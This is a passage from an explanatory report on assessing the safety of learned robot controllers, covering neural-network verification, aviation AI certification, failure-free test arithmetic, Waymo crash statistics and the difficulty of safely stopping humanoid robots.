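A learned controller's internal state is hard to read. A conventional program stores the distance to the nearest person in a variable, and a tester can check that value with a tape measure. In a vision-language-action model, any such information is spread over thousands of numbers that also encode other things. If the robot hits a worker while reaching, investigators can't readily tell whether the model missed the worker, misjudged the distance or misinterpreted the instruction, and each fault would need a different repair. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on 438 works, lists limited interpretability and diagnosability among the field's challenges.

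Testers also have more difficulty predicting which changes in input will alter a network's response. The retreat rule changes its response at exactly 80 newtons, so a tester knows to concentrate there. A network has many such boundaries in places nobody chose, and a reflection or an unfamiliar glove may push an image across one. Good results on two images are therefore weak evidence of how the network will respond to images in between. Bezzecchi and colleagues rightly object to calling such models random, since a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, but an assessor can't easily tell which inputs the network treats as similar.

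If a model's stated confidence were reliable, engineers could make a robot slow down whenever that confidence fell. A model is calibrated if it is right in about 99 of every 100 cases in which its stated confidence is 99 percent. Kim and colleagues report that current models are poorly calibrated when conditions differ from their training data, and that they also tend to hallucinate and are weak at relating words to positions in space. A robot that relied only on this safeguard would not slow down when its model was confident but wrong.

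Even the response time of a learned controller is less certain than that of an emergency stop, which is fixed. At two bytes per parameter, OpenVLA takes up about 14 gigabytes, and the computer must reread those parameters from memory for each token it generates. Grover and colleagues explain that this traffic competes with incoming sensor data and can delay the controller enough to miss a control deadline.

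### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tested. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A verification program then tries to prove that every input in the range produces an output that meets the condition, or to find one that doesn't. A common property to check is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel of a given image changes by no more than a small amount.

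A toy controller shows how such a proof works. Its only input, x, is the hand's offset from its planned path and lies between −1 and 1. One of its two neurons outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The controller adds the two outputs and multiplies the sum by 100 to get the force in newtons. The engineer wants to prove that the force never exceeds 150 newtons.

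The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method puts their sum between 0 and 2, and the force could apparently reach 200 newtons. The proof fails even though the controller is safe. The two neurons can't both output 1, because x can't be positive and negative at once, but the intervals don't preserve that connection.

A verifier can account for the connection between the two neurons by splitting the range at zero. In each half, one neuron outputs zero and the other at most 1, so the force never exceeds 100 newtons. The verifier can also replace each neuron with a straight line that is never below the neuron's true output. These lines, (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1 for every x, which gives the same limit without splitting. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines the two techniques by passing linear bounds through the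 network, tightening them, and splitting the problem where they are still too loose.

Splitting makes large networks slow to verify because each neuron that could be either active or inactive within the range can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, the worst case is 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although good bounds usually determine the state of many neurons without a split.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that encode logic puzzles as small networks. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve all such puzzles quickly, and no known method does. Factors other than size also affect how hard a network is to verify. Another set contains networks that a program called ReluSplitter has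 rewritten to be harder to verify while behaving exactly as before.

### What current verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The competition grew to eleven teams and 30 sets in 2026. The table gives examples of the problems the organisers set in 2026. The verifiers don't necessarily solve every instance.

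| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold for every state within set bounds, described by 2 to 6 variables |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets a stated condition across ranges of 5 inputs |
| Vision transformers for small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
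| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera shifts or turns very slightly |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

The properties most useful to a robot assessor are at the top of the table, where the networks are smallest. A safety certificate that holds for every state of a machine resembles a real safety requirement. The properties verified for the larger image networks are much narrower. In MetaRoom, a typical camera shift is 10 micrometres, while the camera on a walking humanoid moves by centimetres. A proof of local robustness also doesn't check whether the network's original answer is correct. If the network has mistaken a crouching worker for a box, the proof shows only that it will keep making that mistake when the pixels change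 slightly.

The two vision transformers are the most similar to current robot models, but they were cut to two or three layers because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. OpenVLA has about 90,000 times as many parameters as the larger one. It has only about 50 times as many as VGG-16, but VGG-16 has a simpler architecture and only classifies images.

Making a network slightly larger can make it harder to verify, as one set of results in the 2026 report shows. Researchers trained two image classifiers specifically to be easy to verify, one wider than the other, and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The wider network classified 85.4 percent of the images correctly, against 83.5 percent for the narrower one. But the verifier could prove its answer correct and stable for only 60.3 percent of the images, against 66.0 percent for the narrower network,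 and ran out of time on 14.3 percent instead of 6.6 percent. When the researchers trained and tested the networks with pixel changes four times as large, the verifier rarely ran out of time on either network, but it could prove the answer correct and stable for only about 35 percent of the images.

The verifier is also software and can be wrong. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one, and some problems contain hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that claim false proofs. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they may not hold on a robot's computer, which rounds. Verifiers are getting easier to build. Two people built vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

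These tools are useful now for small learned components, such as a network that sets a joint's stiffness from a few sensor readings. For larger networks, Ladner and colleagues also describe a fallback in which the verifier NNV uses a statistical method to give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. Faster verifiers would solve only part of the problem for a whole vision-language-action model, because someone would still have to express "a person is in the way" as a range of pixel values.

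### How aviation has approached the problem

Aviation has worked on certifying neural networks for longer than robotics has, and its software rules are more specific. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explained why existing standards can't be reliably applied to AI.

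The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with the concept of learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. An applicant has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it hasn't seen. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the process, developers document where the data came from and whether it covers the intended operating conditions. They test the trained model on independent data and estimate how far its performance will carry over to new inputs. Then they freeze the model and check that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained. With these steps, developers can again trace requirements to data, training runs and a particular version of the model, though still not to individual parameters.

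Quantifying how well a model generalises is among the hardest of these tasks. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for concrete ways to meet its learning assurance objectives. The agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September 2026, the agency had not yet responded to the public comments. A June 2026 concept paper extends the agency's work to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Both are relevant to robots that act without supervision and improve through practice.

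The joint committee's standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to give applicants one method accepted in both places. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. Its publication has been delayed. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming to publish it by the end of that year. By August the target was June 2026, according to SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December, with an analysis of reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

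According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA also plans to exclude A and B at first, and to accept only models that engineers train offline on labelled examples.

Conventional software has an expensive but established path to certification, but it is unclear whether AI-enabled systems have any path, according to NASA's *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance* (Morris and Brat, 2025). NASA's approach is to carefully change ARP4754B and ARP4761A, the standards for developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety, and to involve certifying authorities such as the FAA. This keeps the learned component inside a familiar process, but someone still has to decide what evidence about the component is good enough.

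### Whether certification requires understanding

The FAA puts less weight than EASA on how developers built a model and more on how the finished model behaves. It has told industry that it wants evidence about the model's precision and expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes, its behaviour inside and outside its intended domain, and the completeness of the data. An applicant could supply all of this evidence without interpreting the model's parameters.

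Certifiers have good reason to accept test results as evidence for learned controllers. They already rely on parts, such as the contactors in an emergency stop, whose failure rates come from tests rather than from first principles. Examiners license pilots and drivers based on how they perform, without examining how their brains work. A network with fixed weights is in some ways easier to examine than a person, because engineers can copy it, run it on a million recorded scenes and repeat any test.

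Aviation also has a precedent. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow algorithm for recommending cruising altitudes with a compact neural network. The FAA approved the company's method of showing compliance, which was to submit a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. But the function is level D, and the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation.

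The comparison with contactors fails because contactors wear out at different times, while a network's failures are systematic, like programming mistakes. The comparison with drivers is also weak. People share the ability to recognize a pedestrian in a carnival costume, so an examiner who sees a learner stop for a pedestrian can assume that the learner would also stop for one in costume, but cannot safely assume the same of a network.

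Understanding a controller also lets an assessor learn more from each test. An assessor who has read the retreat rule knows that a correct response at 81 newtons means a correct response at 90, because the same comparison handles both. Without a readable rule, the assessor needs separate evidence for each condition that might matter. Behavioural evidence can therefore replace understanding, but more serious failures require more of it. Gathering enough is practical for an altitude adviser but much harder for a safety function at performance level e. The decision to start with levels C and D is consistent with this reasoning.

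*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* calls for understanding mainly where software makes executive decisions, such as whether to walk around a worker or wait. For software that interprets sensor data, it recommends that developers minimise misinterpretations and ensure that those that remain don't lead to unsafe behaviour. This division is sensible for a robot with separate modules but difficult to apply to a vision-language-action model, where one network both interprets the scene and chooses the movement.

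### What explanations can contribute

EASA expects some explanation even of models that nobody can fully interpret. Engineers and certifiers need enough detail to investigate faults, and users need enough to judge the system's advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, rule extraction and more interpretable designs as ways to explain a model's behavior, and note that EASA expects additional safety measures when a full explanation is not possible.

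A heatmap marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, so it can expose a bad shortcut. If a humanoid stops for workers but the heatmap highlights their yellow vests, its developers know to test it with people who aren't wearing vests. A heatmap that highlights the right object is weaker evidence that the network is behaving correctly. If the heatmap centres on a worker's hand, the network could be avoiding the hand or reaching for the part the worker is holding.

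Rule extraction produces a simple set of rules that approximates the network's behaviour. An assessor can read those rules, but the robot runs the network, and the two may differ in the unusual cases that matter for safety. Similarly, if a robot model describes its plan in words but a separate part of the model generates the movement, a sensible description doesn't guarantee a sensible movement.

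Explanations of a controller's outputs are more useful for helping developers find faults than for showing an assessor that none remain. A heatmap, for example, describes one output at a time, whereas a force limit has to hold for every movement.

An explanation helps users only if they have time to read it. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews compare options. Its maker says the crew can trace the software's reasoning and the pilot still makes the decision. A pilot choosing between two airports may have several minutes to check that reasoning, while a worker standing next to a humanoid robot has perhaps half a second before its arm reaches them.

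## How much testing would be enough

If an assessor can't learn enough by inspecting a controller, the remaining option is to run the robot and count its failures. This works well for common failures. An afternoon is enough to find out that a robot drops one box in fifty. Serious accidents have to be far rarer, and the rarer a failure is supposed to be, the longer a test has to run before a result of no failures is useful evidence.

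### The arithmetic of a test without failures

Suppose a robot has the same small probability p of a dangerous failure in every hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. It gets through one hour safely with probability 1 − p, and through n hours with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, the robot has a 90 percent chance of getting through a 100-hour test without a failure, so a clean result is very weak evidence that p is any lower. Its chance of getting through a 3,000-hour test is only 5 percent.

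Engineers often ask for 95 percent confidence, which means choosing n so that a robot with failure rate p would pass only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so the required test length is about 3/p. To show with 95 percent confidence that failures happen less than once in a million hours, testers need three million hours without a failure. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50 percent it becomes 0.7. If one failure occurs during a test at 95 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.7, so the test must run more than 50 percent longer.

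*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, testers would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much easier to test for, because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. About four million miles without an injury would be enough, which the same fleet could drive in roughly two months.

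A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5 percent chance of passing the test by completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times safer would still fail about one time in four. Measuring the actual death rate, instead of just setting an upper limit on it, takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a rate like the human one to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. The fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Safer cars would need even more miles because deaths would be rarer.

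### What prior knowledge can save

RAND's calculation assumes no prior knowledge of a car's safety, so it treats a carefully engineered car and a carelessly built one the same until they have driven some miles. Assessors usually know something about a car before it is tested. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to include such knowledge, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends it.

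Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as test results come in. Few assessors can justify a probability for every rate, and when a test has no failures, the arbitrary parts of their guess can determine the conclusion. The conservative version therefore requires only one partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the car has met its engineering goal. Many complete sets of probabilities fit that belief, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable conclusion.

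In one example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but testing only has to show that it is as safe as they are. If no one dies in testing, the least favourable starting assumption is that the car has a 90 percent chance of exactly meeting its goal and a 10 percent chance of being very slightly worse than a human driver. The starting odds in favour of the car are then 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and they reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles.

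An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence that the goal is met, or odds of 1 to 9, needs 476 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Confidence, before road testing, that the goal is met | Miles without a death needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
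| 95 percent | None |

In the last row, an assessor who is already 95 percent sure that the car is 100 times safer than people doesn't need to test the weaker claim at all. The method reduces road testing by relying on this initial confidence, which other evidence has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They would set the level of confidence according to how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults in long use. Few developers of learned controllers have such a record.

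Strong initial confidence also makes a failure more damaging. After one death, the assessor who started with 90 percent confidence needs 3.88 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, while a Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely needs 1.15 billion. A death is very unlikely if the car has met its goal, so it shifts much of the probability to the possibility that the car has not.

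Moving the car to new surroundings also weakens the evidence. Suppose it has driven its 69 million miles in one city and the developer wants to make the same claim in another. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the car needs about 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99 percent confident that it will be at least as safe there, and about 170 million more if the assessor is 80 percent confident. The same calculation applies to a new software version.

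### The hours a humanoid would need

Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoid, has one of the longer working records in the industry. It operates in nine customer facilities and has logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The company hasn't said that those hours were free of dangerous failures. If they were, the rule above would support a dangerous failure rate below 3/65,000, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is one failure in 2.5 years of continuous running.

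The next table compares that with the performance levels in ISO 13849-1. It assumes a fleet of 150 robots running continuously. The fleet size comes from an Agility executive's description of a large warehouse installation.

| Performance level | Rate must be below | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 150 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 8 days |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12 weeks |
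| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 9 months |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 2.3 years |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 23 years |

Performance levels apply to single safety functions, not to whole robots, but the comparison still shows the scale of the problem for a learned function such as noticing a person. Conservative Bayesian inference would help here too, reducing the testing from 30 million hours to 7.5 million for an assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the function fails less than once in a billion hours. That would still take the 150 robots almost six years, and someone would have to justify the 90 percent confidence.

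Agility's hours are weaker evidence than the total suggests, because earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers. A robot that can't recognise people may run for years in an enclosure without showing the fault. Even in an open aisle, that function is tested only when somebody is within reach. If that is 1 percent of the time, only 650 of 65,000 hours are relevant. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to work without barriers and has new sensors and legs, so the older robots' record only partly applies to it.

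The calculation also assumes that the test hours are varied enough to represent future work. A robot that spends 7,000 hours stacking the same bins in the same corner is mostly repeating one test.

Less demanding claims are practical to test. Zhao and colleagues cite vehicles for industrial or agricultural use in restricted areas. If the limit is one failure per 1,000 miles and the goal is ten times better, 90 percent initial confidence reduces the test to fewer than 1,000 miles. RAND's method needs only two or three times as many. A slow, light robot that can't seriously hurt anyone could fall into this group, but a humanoid carrying a heavy box past people probably couldn't.

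### Why success rates don't help

Robot developers publish many test results, but most measure how often a robot finishes its task. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

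These scores measure how often the robots complete their tasks, so the failure rates of 4 and 39 percent don't show how dangerous the robots are. A robot that leaves a part in the tray has failed at its task but hurt nobody. A robot can also complete its task while swinging an elbow through the space where a worker usually stands. A robot that succeeds 61 percent of the time and freezes whenever it is unsure could be safer than one that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and occasionally throws a part.

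Counting dangerous events in the same trials wouldn't be enough either. If 100 attempts include no dangerous event, testers can conclude only that such events happen in fewer than about 3 percent of attempts. At one attempt per minute, that allows up to 1.8 dangerous events per hour, 18 million times the limit for performance level e. The scores are good evidence of what robots can do, and a low score may mean that factory workers will often have to step in. But the scores don't measure the hourly rate of dangerous events, which an assessor needs.

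### Simulation

A simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, faster than real time, without hurting anyone. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated distance was 36 times what RAND's calculation requires, but it doesn't settle the question, because a simulated mile is weaker evidence than a real one.

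If a humanoid completes 300 million simulated hours without a dangerous failure, the rule gives a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, but only for hazards that the simulator includes. Suppose the simulator omits the low sun that can blind a camera at a loading door, and that sun causes one dangerous failure every 100,000 hours. The true rate is then 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times higher, and another billion simulated hours wouldn't reveal the omission. Engineers can compare the simulator with reality by running the same thousand grasps or footsteps in both. Good agreement in ordinary conditions is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate in the one situation in ten million that causes an accident.

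Simulation is more convincing when the situations come from real events. Waymo describes research that reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is useful evidence that the software avoids mistakes that kill people today. It can't show how often the software makes mistakes that no human driver would make, because records of human crashes don't include them.

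Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for the UK's defence laboratory, accept both simulated and real trials as grounds for confidence in a learned sensor. They also want developers to record and answer any reasons to doubt each claim, such as tests that covered too little.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Most hours of ordinary operation are uneventful, so testers can save time by staging dangerous situations. For example, a worker might step out from behind a shelf into a humanoid's path once in every 10,000 hours. If testers stage this 3,000 times with a padded dummy and the robot stops every time, the probability of failure per encounter is below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying this by the frequency of encounters gives fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The trials would take a few weeks, while getting the same evidence from ordinary operation would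 take 30 million hours.

The reduction in testing depends on how often workers step out. If they do so once an hour instead, the same 3,000 trials support a rate of only 10⁻³ per hour, which is 10,000 times worse. The staged encounters must also resemble real ones in lighting, clothing and speed, and the result covers only this hazard. Testers would need similar trials, and an estimate of frequency, for every other way the robot might hurt someone, so they would again face the problem of listing situations in advance.

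Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, argues that listing test cases stops working for robots that learn by trial and error, because they can behave in too many ways. Kolhar, who tests humanoids at the robot maker Figure AI, would rather use many random simulations together with software that searches for surroundings in which the robot fails. Such a search can find faults that no engineer thought of, which developers can then fix. It is much less useful for estimating how often the robot would fail in a warehouse, because it deliberately picks unusual cases. If the search finds no failures, the robot may be safe, or the search may have missed them.

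### Near misses

Near misses happen more often than injuries, so an assessor can estimate their rate sooner. If a humanoid came too close to a person once every 1,000 hours, 65,000 hours would include about 65 such events, enough to estimate their rate to within about 25 percent. To convert that into an injury rate, the assessor would need the ratio of near misses to injuries, which nobody can measure before injuries have occurred. The ratio can also change, for example if a software update eliminates hundreds of harmless close passes but leaves collisions as likely as before.

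Developers of self-driving cars have long counted disengagements, which occur when a human safety driver takes over from the software, and many people have taken a falling count as a sign of progress. Zhao and colleagues fitted forecasting models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found the models useful for planning tests, but they warn that treating the count as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. As the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, and so miss some moments when they should take over. If regulators judge a company by the count, it also has a reason to discourage drivers from intervening.

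### Safety benchmarks for robots

Some benchmarks test for safety. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether a model can identify dangerous instructions and situations, with some scenarios taken from hospital injury reports. A model that can't identify the danger of putting a soft toy on a hot stove is unfit to run a household robot, and a benchmark can detect that failure in an hour.

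Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a model that handles 1,000 independent scenarios correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 0.3 percent on scenarios of that kind. At that rate, a robot that met one such situation per hour would make a dangerous mistake about every two weeks. Many of these tests also use words or pictures to assess a model's judgement, but whether the robot injures someone depends on how its arm moves. Buyers also have no common set of results to compare. Kolhar points out that somebody could buy a humanoid for $14,000 in 2026 with no standardised test protocol behind it.

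These methods are all worth using together because each finds faults that the others miss. But their results are hard to combine because they come in different units. Converting them into dangerous failures per hour requires assumptions about frequency and realism that are often less certain than the tests.

### The record of driverless taxis

RAND researchers concluded that developers couldn't drive enough miles before putting self-driving cars into service. Waymo has since accumulated the miles by running a taxi service. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Quartz (2026) puts the total through March at more than 220 million, so the fleet drove at most about 51 million miles from April through June.

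For each type of crash, the company compares its cars with human drivers on similar streets in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |

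Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

Comparing Waymo's crash rate fairly with that of human drivers requires adjustments, because Waymo must report even minor crashes to the federal road safety agency, while people often don't report theirs to anyone. The company therefore raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 percent that are not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably favours the human drivers. It also leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

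The best check on these numbers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. The researchers took every federal crash report on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They counted doubtful cases against the vehicles.

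That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure, which came from a different method. The advantage ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but Waymo had driven very few miles there. There were too few crashes with cyclists to tell whether Waymo was better or worse.

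None of the crashes in the IIHS study was fatal. At the human rate in the same data, there would have been about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than people would have had about a one in three chance of having none. Waymo has now driven more than five times as many miles, but says that is still too few for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it doesn't publish them as a separate category. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that number applies only if there have been no deaths.

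Critics also note that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which they deployed fell by a similar amount. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues stress that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Analysts cited by Quartz note that the cars keep to city roads that the company has already mapped. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

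The trade association NAMIC says its member insurers, too, still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have supplied some of this data. Across 25 million miles, they found 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in recent car models. The comparison with recent models answers the objection that Waymo has fewer claims only because its cars are newer.

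Waymo's figures combine many software versions, so they describe the service's history better than the version on the road today. There is still strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where Waymo operates. But that evidence came from large-scale operation, so regulators had to allow the cars on the road before it existed.

Humanoid makers could build a similar record, but they lack some of the data that made this one possible. Police reports and traffic surveys gave researchers a human crash rate for each city, but no comparable figure exists for how often a person carrying boxes through a warehouse injures a colleague. Researchers also need a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than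 people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the present data system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. For a humanoid, the closest equivalent of a mile is an hour with a person within reach, and a total such as Agility's 65,000 hours doesn't separate those hours from the rest.

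## Robots that cannot be made safe by cutting the power

An assessor can accept a lot of doubt about a factory arm's software, because cutting the power makes the arm harmless whatever the software does. A two-legged robot lacks this fallback. It stays upright only because its software constantly corrects its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. Its safe state is standing balanced, which depends on the software the assessor doubts.

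The usual standards for stopping machines assume that a machine is fail-passive, meaning that it is safe without energy. Some robots are not, and Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. One example is the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree that weighs about 35 kilograms and is 1.27 metres tall. If it toppled stiffly, like a pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6 metres per second. The *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor, warns that the emergency stop puts the G1 into a damping mode in which it slowly falls to the ground. The manual also advises against shutting the robot down while it is standing. Anyone who does so has to hold it and lower it by hand.

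MIT Technology Review reports that an IEEE group studying standards for humanoids identified physical stability as the main safety concern.

### Stop categories

Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three ways of stopping a machine in EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, as a conventional emergency stop does. In category 1, the control system keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it. In category 2, the machine brakes under control and the power stays on.

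An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or 1, according to a manual by the motor maker JVL that cites the standard. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode and rules it out for stopping in danger. Categories 0 and 1 both end with the power off, but a humanoid that stops walking keeps its power on to stay balanced.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's stop to category 1, but they leave the classification open until someone establishes whether and when the power goes off. If the power never goes off, the stop fits category 2 better and can't serve as the emergency stop that the standard requires.

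Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of the company's Digit humanoid that had its safety controller outside the robot and fell over if communication failed. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit comes to a controlled halt before it loses power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) adds that the onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d. That rating is good evidence that the controller will order a stop when it should, but not that Digit will stay upright while stopping. Agility kept the robots it had deployed behind barriers.

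### Why the moment of the stop matters

Engineers often model a walking robot as an upside-down pendulum, with its mass at the top and its foot at the pivot. The capture point is the place on the floor where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. In the simplest model, it lies ahead of the centre of mass by

v × √(h/g)

where v is the walking speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.7 metres, a plausible value for a G1, the capture point is 8 centimetres ahead at 0.3 metres per second, 27 centimetres at 1 metre per second and 53 centimetres at the robot's top speed of 2 metres per second. If the foot on the ground extends past the capture point, the robot can stop where it is. Otherwise it has to take at least one more step.

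How fast a walking robot can stop depends on where it is in its step. Ding and colleagues explain that with both feet on the ground, the robot has a wide base and can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it generally can't freeze and has to place that foot first. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that China's new humanoid standard requires a robot that loses contact with its control system to adopt a "minimum risk condition", such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms. Freezing is sensible when a robot is standing still, but in mid-step it could cause a fall.

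Stopping sooner makes a press safer, but a humanoid that halts too abruptly can lose its balance and fall on the person it stopped for. A software crash, a lost sensor signal or a shove could still topple it after a successful stop. It also needs power to stay upright, and the G1's battery lasts only about two hours, whereas a paper guillotine stays safe for as long as its contactors are open.

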